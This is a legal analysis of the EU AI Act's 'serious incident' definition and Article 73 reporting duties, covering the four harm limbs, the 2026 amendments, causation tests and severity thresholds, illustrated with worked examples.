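# The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident": what Article 3(49) covers and how to apply it

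## What Article 3(49) says, when it applies and how it was drafted

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect on different dates. It bans a short list of practices, sets strict product rules for "high-risk" systems, and imposes few or no duties for most other AI systems. It also requires companies to tell public authorities when certain things go badly wrong. The Act calls such an event a "serious incident" and defines the term in Article 3(49).

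The definition has an opening and four branches, which lawyers call limbs. The opening requires "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms. In the current text, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets it out, the harms are these:

- Limb (a) is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health".
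- Limb (b) is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", for example of a power grid or a water network.
- Limb (c) is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Discrimination law is the obvious case.
- Limb (d) is "serious harm to property or the environment".

An event needs to meet only one of the definition's four limbs to count as a serious incident. Three limbs contain the word "serious", but limb (c), on fundamental rights, does not, which matters a good deal when deciding how grave a rights violation must be. The definition uses the present-tense verb "leads", so on its face it requires harm that has happened and excludes near misses.

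The opening also refers to any AI system, not only high-risk ones. A customer-service chatbot that gives lethal advice can therefore cause a serious incident under Article 3(49), yet its maker may not have to report it, because the main reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. Whether anyone must report a serious incident is a separate question, which depends on who is involved and what kind of system it is.

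### Who is involved, and which systems count

If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider because it developed the system, or had it developed, and markets it under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system in a professional capacity. A job-seeker who uses a chatbot at home to improve a job application is neither, since the Act exempts purely personal use. The software company would still be covered if it were based in California, because the Act applies to providers who place systems on the EU market wherever they are established.

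The CV-sorting tool is a high-risk AI system. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives recruitment software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, or is itself such a product, can also be high-risk.

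Section A of Annex I covers lifts, toys, medical devices and similar goods, while Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products, and the incident-reporting article is not among them. A fatal crash caused by a car's driving software can therefore satisfy limb (a) but does not have to be reported under the AI Act and is left to vehicle law.

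Reports about high-risk systems normally go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which are broadly capable models that other products run on. Providers of the most capable of these models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

### The reports that a serious incident triggers

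Article 73 puts the duty on the provider of the high-risk system, who must report to the authority of the Member State where the incident occurred. The latest permissible dates vary with the harm:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Limb (b), critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
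| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. In general, the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so a provider who finds the link on day three cannot wait until day fifteen to report. For a death, suspecting a causal link is enough to require a report. A provider who needs more time to establish the facts may file an incomplete report and complete it later. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* recommends this for infrastructure failures when nobody can tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible.

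Article 73 leaves some doubt about whose awareness starts the reporting period, because it refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". Suppose the supermarket chain notices on Monday that the tool rejects every applicant from one ethnic group, and the software company hears of it on Thursday. If "where applicable" covers every deployer who notices first, the company has already lost three days of its reporting time. The phrase more plausibly covers only a deployer who has to report in the provider's place, a situation the Act provides for.

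Article 3(61) defines a "widespread infringement" as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across several Member States. Under the European Commission's draft, such an infringement falls under the two-day rule in Article 73(3) only if it is also a serious incident, although the rule mentions widespread infringements alongside limb (b) incidents as if either were enough. The Commission's reading seems right, because the rule only brings forward "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 concerns only serious incidents.

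After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. If the report concerns limb (c), the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law.

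Deployers have fewer duties. Under Article 26(5), a deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting obligations. In its draft, the Commission proposes that a deployer should pass on news of the incident within 24 hours, and that a provider who has not answered within that time counts as unreachable.

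A 2026 amendment sends some of these reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers report to the AI Office when the same company develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority of the provider's home state. There are exceptions for systems built on the company's own model, including AI in Annex I products and safety components of critical infrastructure, and reports on those still go to national authorities.

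### Where only limb (c) remains reportable

Two paragraphs of Article 73 narrow the reporting duty where another EU law already requires incident reports. Paragraph 10 covers medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics such as laboratory tests. If AI in a device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under medical-device law and not under the AI Act. The AI Act still requires reports only for incidents under limb (c), such as a diagnostic system working less well for one ethnic group, if the difference breaches equality law.

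Paragraph 9 does the same for Annex III systems whose providers "are subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting obligations. The Act does not name those laws. The European Commission names three in its draft:

- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) obliges operators of essential services to notify significant disruptions within 24 hours.
- The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.
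- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) obliges financial entities to report major computer-related incidents.

Annex III treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission observes in the draft that CER and NIS2 cover all these sectors, and concludes that providers of such systems need to report only violations of fundamental rights. Limb (b) covers the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and has the shortest reporting deadline. Oddly, on the Commission's reading, it would hardly ever require a report from the providers whose systems are most likely to cause such disruption.

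The exception removes limbs (a), (b) and (d), leaving only limb (c). If a dosing system in a waterworks poisons a town, neither the deaths under limb (a) nor the contamination under limb (d) has to be reported. The Commission's examples of what is reportable are a load-shedding system that cuts power to poor districts first because it uses a proxy for household income, and a maintenance system that ranks pipe replacements by a variable correlated with ethnicity.

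The wording of paragraph 9 gives some reason to doubt this reading. The exception depends on whether the *provider* is subject to an equivalent reporting law, but CER and NIS2 mostly bind the entity that runs the infrastructure, which is usually the deployer under the AI Act. For example, if a small firm sells a grid-control system to a national grid operator, the operator must report a blackout under NIS2, but the firm may have no such duty. In that case, the condition in paragraph 9 is not met. The Commission infers from the sector that the exception applies, without addressing whether the provider itself is subject to such a law. A provider who relied on the draft and did not report an incident might still have had to report it, because the draft cannot change the text of the Act.

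There is still a case for the Commission's approach, because paragraph 9 exists to prevent double reporting and a national authority will usually learn of a blackout from the grid operator within a day. But the authority learns from a cybersecurity notification only that a service failed. The provider is better placed to know whether an AI system was at fault and whether the same system runs in other networks. Those facts bear on early warning of "potentially harmful patterns", which the Commission lists first among the aims of Article 73.

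Even on the Commission's reading, limb (b) still applies in a few cases. A high-risk system from outside the infrastructure heading can disable infrastructure, for example when a biometric access system at a power station fails and leads to irreparable damage. The Commission's draft also explains when an incident reported under NIS2 is a serious incident under the AI Act, which suggests that the two can overlap.

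The 2026 amendment has probably further narrowed the range of systems covered. According to recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "safety function" does not include functions that solely serve performance optimisation or service efficiency. Unless its failure would itself endanger people or property, the pipe-ranking system from the draft might now fall outside the high-risk class, in which case it would trigger no Article 73 report.

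### What is in force in December 2026

Article 3(49) has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the rest of the Act's first two chapters. Article 73's starting date is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives it as 2 August 2026, the general date of application in Article 113. However, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products because, according to Recital 40, technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late.

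The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the legislature did not change its date, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 73 appears to have nothing to apply to yet. It binds providers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk. This is an inference, because the legislature does not state it explicitly in the amendment. One could argue instead that the legislature postponed three sections by name, so it must have meant Article 73 to bind anyone whose product fits the description in Annex III.

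The transitional rule in Article 111(2) makes that counter-argument hard to sustain. If a high-risk system was placed on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if the system later undergoes significant changes in design. This limit applies to all the operators' obligations under the Act, including those in Article 73. A recruitment tool already on sale in December 2026 falls under this rule.

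This transitional rule will also still apply after the postponement ends. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model stay exempt as long as the design doesn't change. Some recruitment and credit-scoring tools could therefore remain outside Article 73 for years after December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

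The starting date of the deployer's duty is clear, because Article 26(5) is in Section 3 of Chapter III, which the legislature expressly postponed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same date, 2 December 2027, for the duty in Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess the impact of Annex III systems on fundamental rights.

Machinery is no longer subject to Article 73, because the amendment moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements, including ones that reflect Article 73, to machinery law by 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft guidance predates the amendment and still lists machinery among the products subject to Article 73.

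Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. The draft seems unfinished. Several lists end in empty brackets, and the Commission promises to explain later how the Act fits with other reporting laws. The draft does not bind courts, but it is still the best evidence of how the Commission understands the definition.

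### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with the definition in Article 3(44) and the reporting duty in Article 62. The definition adopted in 2024 differed from the proposal in three respects and kept one feature that might have been dropped.

| Point | Proposal of April 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that did not happen | Included events that "might have led or might lead" to harm | Includes only events that lead to harm |
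| Fundamental rights | In the reporting article | In the definition, as limb (c) |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Serious and irreversible | Serious and irreversible |
| Word for injury and loss | "Damage" | "Harm" |

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets a provision from its wording, its context and the purpose of the law, and treats drafting history as supporting evidence. A phrase deleted during drafting can confirm a reading that the final text already suggests, but it will rarely override that text.

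By that standard, the first change matters most. The Commission's proposal included words that covered potential harm, and the final text omits them. Anyone who argues that "indirectly" still covers near misses has to explain why the legislature would delete those words if it meant to keep near misses in the definition.

The move of fundamental rights into the definition is more ambiguous. The 2021 proposal made malfunctions that breached fundamental-rights obligations reportable separately from serious incidents, whereas now they are one kind of serious incident. This supports the Commission's argument in the draft guidance that limb (c) covers only grave infringements, since the term "serious incident" now applies to all four limbs. But the drafters included the word "serious" in each of the other limbs and left it out of limb (c).

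The omission looks more significant when compared with the definitions of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. It defines an "AI incident" and, more strictly, a "serious AI incident", and the European Commission reproduces both definitions in its draft. The stricter one requires a *serious* violation of human rights or a *serious* breach of the law protecting them. Limb (c) has no such qualifier, so it resembles the ordinary definition, while the other three limbs match the stricter one. The drafters may have thought that any breach of fundamental rights is serious by nature, or they may have overlooked the mismatch, and the final wording is consistent with either explanation.

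The word "irreversible" stayed in the definition from the first text to the last, and the OECD's stricter definition also uses it. It is therefore unlikely to be a drafting error, even though it excludes a blackout of several days that engineers eventually repair in full. In 2026 the legislature rewrote the definition of "safety component" in the same article but left point 49 unchanged. This is only weak evidence that it meant to keep the wording, because the amendment was meant to simplify compliance and did not involve a general review of the definitions.

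The least can be inferred from the change from "damage" to "harm". "Damage" suggests something physical, or at least something that can be priced, while "harm" more naturally includes psychological injury. A claimant with severe AI-related depression might therefore cite the change to argue that limb (a) covers their condition. But the Act also defines "risk" in terms of "harm", and the drafters may just have wanted to use one word throughout.

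## Deciding whether an AI system led to the harm

A company that hears of a death or a discriminatory rejection has to work out whether its AI system was involved. Article 3(49) requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system that led, "directly or indirectly", to the harm. The Act defines none of these words, so most of the detail comes from the Commission's draft guidance.

### What counts as an "incident or malfunctioning"

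In the draft, the European Commission treats a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. It describes an incident more loosely, as an unplanned deviation in performance. The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between the two, and it doesn't say which of them each of its examples illustrates. The examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

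That line makes no difference for most events, but it matters when a system causes harm while working exactly as its developer designed it. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes and therefore rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If the developer chose postcodes on purpose and the model is as accurate as promised, it has not malfunctioned or deviated from any plan. Yet later in the draft, the Commission gives nearly the same model as an example of a possible serious incident. That example makes sense only if "incident" also covers harm from normal operation. The OECD's definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, avoids the problem by covering the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems.

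A single error seems to be enough, even if it falls within the system's documented performance. If a provider documents that its scan-reading software misses 3% of tumours, one missed tumour is still a misclassification. The burden on providers is limited, because the Act does not require them to report an incident merely because it occurred. They need not report an hour of downtime that harms nobody, for example.

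The fault can also begin outside the system. The banking association AFME, in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), proposed two cases for the final guidance. In one, a recruitment tool starts rejecting a particular group after another company updates the general-purpose model it is built on. In the other, a credit-scoring system misjudges clients from one area because its data feeds are incomplete. AFME raised these cases to complain about overlap with employment and data-protection law, but they are relevant here because both tools produce wrong outputs, and the definition does not depend on the cause.

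### The causal test

Under the Commission's test, an incident causes harm if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". Lawyers call this a but-for test. Applying it means asking whether the harm would still have happened without the AI system's error. For example, if a radiologist would have misread a scan whatever the software showed, the software's error did not cause the resulting harm.

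The words "in its concrete form" make the test easier to meet. German criminal courts use almost the same formula, under which hastening a death counts as causing it. On that reading, an error that kills a patient tonight has caused a death even if the patient would have died of the same illness next month.

Because nobody can be certain what would have happened otherwise, the Commission adds in brackets that the harm must be "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to have occurred. This wording is garbled. "More probable" suggests a chance above 50%, while "reasonably likely" could mean less, and the Commission doesn't say which applies.

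Under Article 73(2), the provider must report once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). This wording sets how sure the provider must be before it reports, whereas Article 3(49) concerns what happened. The Commission combines the two when it writes that an incident must be "causal, or likely to be causal", citing Article 73(2).

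It is better to separate the question of whether the system led to the harm from the question of whether the provider must report. Whether an error led to a death does not depend on what anyone knows, but the provider may have to report before it knows the answer. If the investigation later finds that the system did not lead to the death, there was no serious incident, but the provider was still right to report.

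No one has put a number on "reasonable likelihood". The threshold is probably below 50%, since a provider has to act on it before completing its investigation. It is probably also higher than a bare possibility, because EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to report when a causal relationship is "reasonably possible", and the legislature chose a stronger word for the AI Act.

### Harm that passes through a human decision

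Many high-risk systems only advise, and a person then acts on the advice. The word "indirectly" keeps these cases inside the definition. The Commission gives four examples:

- Software analyses a medical image incorrectly, and the physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
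- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan.
- A recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

In the medical examples, a doctor could have overruled the software, while in the recruitment example, the employer never looks at the rejected CVs. The Commission treats all four examples as indirect causation, so a human decision between the system's output and the harm does not rule out indirect causation.

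The examples are more useful for deciding whether an AI system caused a harm than for deciding whether the harm must be reported. Software like that in the two medical examples will usually be a medical device, and the AI Act largely exempts its makers from reporting harm to health. A wrongly refused loan is not one of the four listed harms unless the refusal also breaches a law that protects fundamental rights.

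The but-for test is harder to apply when a person acts between the AI system's output and the harm, because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the physician would have diagnosed the patient correctly if the software had been right, and a 70% chance that a correct diagnosis would have prevented the injury. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 49%.

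AFME raised roughly this concern, calling the combination of "likely to be causal" and indirect causality confusing without "quantitative criteria". The complaint is fair, but a precise threshold would help less than AFME may hope, because providers rarely have figures for what a doctor would otherwise have done. Specifying whether "likely" means "more likely than not" or something lower would resolve most of the difficulty.

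Other public comment adds little on causation. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. The scholarly commentary *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raised the problem of judging consistently when an incident "directly or indirectly" involving a high-risk system is serious. The debate may be thin partly because the form for the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* gave respondents 500 characters to explain why they disagreed with its examples of incidents. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, found the limits so tight that it published a longer version of its answers, *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025).

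### Misuse and user error

Paragraph 14 of the draft adds a restriction that is not in Article 3(49). The Commission would recognise causation only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

There is a reasonable argument for limiting reports to harm from intended use and foreseeable misuse. The Act requires providers to manage the risks of those uses, so the limit keeps their duties consistent, and a provider can do little about a user who does something bizarre.

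Foreseeable misuse can be hard to tell from unexpected error. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A doctor accepting a risk score without checking it is clearly foreseeable, because Article 14 warns that people tend to over-rely on AI output. A nurse entering a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether you consider one nurse or many hospitals. Nobody expects a particular nurse to make that mistake on a particular day, but someone across a hundred hospitals certainly will.

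Other definitions are wider. EU medical-device law counts user errors that result from a device's ergonomic features as incidents, as the Commission mentions in a footnote. Perset and Aranda, writing for the OECD, include both intentional and unintentional misuse. The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD "wherever possible", but paragraph 14 is narrower than the OECD's definition.

It also fits poorly with the aim of early warning. Unexpected uses are the ones a provider is least likely to have found in its own tests, and the first report of such a use makes later cases foreseeable. Reporting an event does not make the provider liable for it, so the unfairness of blaming the provider for a user's mistake is a weak reason not to report. Relying on paragraph 14 is also risky because the draft is not binding.

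### A worked example: the emergency call

In an invented example, a caller reports that a man has collapsed. An AI system that ranks emergency calls puts this one too low, the dispatcher follows the ranking, and the ambulance arrives in 25 minutes instead of 8. The man dies. Annex III lists systems of this kind as high-risk, and we assume that no other reporting law displaces Article 73.

The wrong ranking is a misclassification, so there was an incident. The dispatcher's decision makes the causation indirect. The remaining question is whether the man would have lived if the ambulance had come on time.

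Suppose first that help after 25 minutes had no chance of saving him. If prompt help would have given him a 60% chance of survival, the delay meets the "more probable" version of the Commission's test, because he would probably have lived without it. If the chance was 40%, the delay does not meet that version, because he would probably have died anyway. A 40% chance could still be a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link under Article 73(2).

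The figures change if some patients survive even a late ambulance. Take 100 such patients, of whom 60 would survive with prompt help and 20 would survive even with late help. After a late ambulance 80 die, and 40 of those 80 would have lived if it had been on time. For a patient who has died, the chance that the delay made the difference is therefore 50%, not 60%. (This assumes that anyone who survives a late ambulance would also have survived an early one.)

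| Survival with help in 8 minutes | Survival with help in 25 minutes | Chance that the delay cost this patient's life | More probable than not? | Reasonable likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | No, but only just | Yes |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | No | Probably |
| 40% | 20% | 25% | No | Doubtful |

The table covers only whether the patient would have survived. If "concrete form" includes the time of death, the delay may be causal even in the bottom row, because a patient who could not be saved might still have lived some hours or days longer with prompt care. That reading makes it hard for a provider to rule out causation by pointing to the patient's poor prognosis.

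In practice the provider should report in all four cases. For a death, a suspected causal link is enough, and a 17-minute delay after a wrong ranking gives ample reason to suspect one. The percentages matter more when the patient is injured but survives, because suspicion alone is then not enough.

The provider should also report the incident if the system instead ranked the call low because the dispatcher picked "fainted" from a menu where "cardiac arrest" was the next line. Under paragraph 14, the provider might call this an unexpected user error and not report it, but a hurried dispatcher picking the neighbouring line is easy to foresee, and the provider can fix the menu's design.

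### Near misses

Suppose instead that the system makes the same mistake, but an ambulance happens to be passing and the man is unharmed. This near miss is not a serious incident, because the error did not lead to any of the listed harms.

The OECD has a separate term for such events. Perset and Aranda define an "AI incident" as an event, or series of events, in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A "serious AI incident" is one that leads to grave harm, such as a death. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which of these to address.

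The definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened. The legislature dropped the words "might lead" from it during drafting, even though it included acts "likely to harm" collective interests in its definition of a widespread infringement. The Commission takes the same approach in its draft. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption, but the Commission treats a NIS2 incident as a serious incident under the AI Act only if the disruption occurred.

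The argument for including near misses is that the man survived by luck. The software has the same fault whether he lives or dies, and an authority can do more good if it learns of the fault before anyone dies. Other industries take near misses seriously for this reason. EU aviation law, for example, requires pilots and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety and lets them report less serious ones voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as design choices for the United States.

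The argument against a duty to report near misses is that it could produce too many reports. Dispatchers might correct dozens of bad rankings a day, and each correction is arguably a near miss. The software industry association BSA warned in *EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025) that reporting every time a model "hiccups" would make the system noisy and worse at spotting serious incidents. BSA was objecting to reports of routine glitches and did not mention near misses, but the same concern applies. A severity threshold would address much of it. The OECD already has a category of "serious AI hazards", which could plausibly lead to death or comparable harm, and a duty limited to near misses of that gravity would exclude most daily corrections. The EU would have to amend the Act to create such a duty.

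Authorities will learn of some near misses through Article 20. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to investigate immediately and inform the market surveillance authority if it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The provider of the emergency-call system might then have to disclose the ranking fault even though the man lived, because the fault remains dangerous.

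## Deciding whether the harm is serious enough

If the man in the emergency-call example survives the late ambulance, the next question is how badly the delay hurt him. The Act doesn't define "serious" or "irreversible", so the detailed tests come from the Commission's 2025 draft guidance. That guidance is still a draft according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank that takes the 2026 amendment into account.

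### Limb (a): death and serious harm to health

Any death qualifies. For injury and illness, the European Commission adapted a list from MDCG 2023-3, a question-and-answer document on reporting incidents with medical devices. Serious harm to health can include:

- a life-threatening illness or injury
- a temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
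- medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment
- a chronic disease or a serious psychological disease
- foetal distress, foetal death or a birth defect

Harm is serious if it meets any one item. The man has suffered serious harm if the late ambulance adds a week to his hospital stay, but not if he goes home on the same day and in the same condition as he would have without the delay.

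Parts of the list set a very low threshold. The Commission gives no minimum length or degree for a "temporary impairment". If a lift's AI-controlled door breaks a passenger's finger, the injury clearly qualifies, but under this wording a wrist that is stiff for two days might too. The item on treatment has the same problem, because almost any treatment prevents some temporary impairment. The Act still requires "serious harm", however, and the Commission says only that such harm "can include" these items. A provider could therefore reasonably decide that the stiff wrist does not count.

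The list also fits its new use poorly. Makers of medical devices mostly report injuries under medical-device law, so the providers who will apply the list make products such as lifts, toys and software for managing workers. Entries such as a "clinically relevant increase in the duration of a surgical procedure" will rarely matter to them.

Psychological disease is likely to matter more to them. In the draft, a disease is serious when it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Suppose monitoring software wrongly flags a warehouse worker as slow, week after week, and she becomes depressed. The harm is serious enough if she can't work or look after herself, but not if she sleeps badly for a fortnight and carries on as usual. The word "disease" suggests a recognised condition rather than distress alone, but the Commission doesn't say whether a doctor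 must have diagnosed it.

In a footnote to this list, the Commission adds that seriousness should generally reflect the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. These factors can't be conditions under limb (a), which refers to "a person's health", so one badly injured person is enough, whatever the injury costs.

### Limb (b): serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. The Act takes this definition from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A disruption of such infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

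"Serious" is an easier condition to meet than "irreversible". The European Commission gives three examples of serious disruption: a disruption that might imminently threaten life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, and "disruption in social and economic activities". The last example excludes very little, since a metro line that stops for two hours disrupts both kinds of activity. If an operator has reported an event under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive because it caused severe operational disruption, the Commission would also treat the disruption as serious. The provider would then only have to decide whether the disruption is irreversible and whether an AI system caused it.

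Irreversibility rules out far more events. The Commission lists these signs of it:

- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the event destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- The event contaminates water, soil or air.
- Essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore them.
- A critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, is permanently out of action, and repair or replacement would take years.
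- A satellite is lost, and replacing it typically takes years.

Suppose an AI system that balances load on a city's power grid misreads demand and shuts the grid down. The city has no electricity for two days, until engineers restart the grid and find nothing broken. Limb (b) does not cover this disruption because, although serious, it was fully reversible. Limb (b) probably would apply if the same error had burned out a large transformer that takes three years to replace. If the two-day outage leads to a death, for example because someone's ventilator at home stops working, it is a serious incident under limb (a).

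The Commission's signs mostly concern damaged equipment, whereas the Act requires an irreversible disruption of "management or operation". Suppose the grid operator routes power around the burned-out transformer within six hours. Customers lose electricity for six hours, but the grid is without the transformer for three years. This seems to count as an irreversible disruption under the Commission's signs, but one could argue from the Act's wording that the disruption ended when operation resumed. The Commission's approach would also mean that a six-hour outage can be a serious incident while a two-day outage is not, which is hard to explain to people affected by the longer outage.

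"Irreversible" has to be read somewhat loosely, though, because operators eventually repair or replace nearly everything, and a strictly literal reading would leave limb (b) with almost nothing to cover. The draft does not make clear how loosely to read it. A transformer with a nine-month delivery time meets one sign of irreversibility, being "not readily available", but falls well short of another, "years-long lead times". The Commission calls these signs aspects to take into account, so neither is a strict condition. Where Article 73 applies, the provider in such a case should file an initial report, as the Commission recommends when irreversibility is still unclear after two days.

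Contamination also shouldn't always count as a sign of irreversible disruption. A chlorine spike that flushes out of the water pipes within a day, for example, isn't irreversible in any ordinary sense.

### Limb (c): which laws protect fundamental rights

Limb (c) covers breaches of legal obligations, so a provider has to identify the obligation that someone has breached and cannot rely on an unfair result alone. The European Commission ties "fundamental rights" to the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which mainly binds EU institutions, and Member States when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice has applied a few Charter rights, including non-discrimination, directly between private parties, but a private employer's or bank's duties usually come from more specific laws.

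Equality law is the clearest case. EU directives prohibit discrimination by race or ethnic origin and by sex, both at work and in access to goods and services. A directive binds Member States, and a private employer has to follow the national law that implements it. That national law must still count as an obligation "under Union law" in limb (c). Otherwise the limb would hardly ever cover discrimination by a private employer, and the Commission's main example, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, would make no sense.

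Gaps in EU equality law limit what limb (c) covers. The general directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment and occupation. If an AI system sets higher health-insurance premiums for members of one religion, the insurer may breach national equality law without breaching that directive. The provider would then have to look at data-protection law, which specially protects data about religious belief.

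Data-protection law fits the wording of limb (c) well. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) states in its first article that it protects fundamental rights, in particular the right to the protection of personal data. The amended Article 2(7) lists the GDPR among four laws that the AI Act leaves unaffected. The others cover data processing by EU institutions, data processing by police and criminal-justice authorities, and privacy in electronic communications. The Act doesn't say that limb (c) refers to these laws, but they are obvious candidates.

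Article 77 is another clue to what limb (c) covers. It gives powers to the national bodies that enforce "obligations under Union law protecting fundamental rights", such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. The quoted phrase is almost the same as the wording of limb (c).

Beyond these two fields, the boundary is uncertain. The Charter also mentions fair working conditions, intellectual property and consumer protection, so a broad reading would bring in large parts of EU law. Both OECD definitions expressly include labour and intellectual-property rights, whereas limb (c) names no particular rights. The Commission wants to read "intended to protect fundamental rights" narrowly, which is sensible for this question. Rules on working time protect workers' rights directly, while a rule on how to label a product's energy use protects fundamental rights only remotely, if at all.

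Even when a provider knows which law applies, it may not know whether anyone has broken it. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, is lawful if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A lender might defend its use of postcodes on that ground, and a court might take years to decide. Article 73 lets a provider act on a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, but it sets no similar standard for whether an infringement has occurred. The Commission's examples don't help, because they name the rights at stake but not the legal provisions. In one, a risk-scoring tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some people's premiums without their consent, "breaching privacy and equality rights".

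### Limb (c): how grave the infringement must be

The biggest dispute about thresholds arises because limb (c) is the only limb that doesn't include the word "serious". The Commission's draft would nevertheless count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", so an infringement would have to be both severe and widespread. Besides the recruitment system, the Commission's examples are a credit-scoring system that excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

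The Commission's main argument is that Article 73 requires reports only of serious incidents. Without a filter, it says, authorities would receive a flow of information about events that need no action from them. This is a real worry in data-protection law. Suppose a recruitment tool keeps 10,000 rejected CVs for one day longer than the employer needs them. That probably breaches the GDPR's limit on how long anyone may store personal data, and the GDPR protects a fundamental right. Read literally, limb (c) makes this a serious incident with the same 15-day deadline as a crippling injury, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

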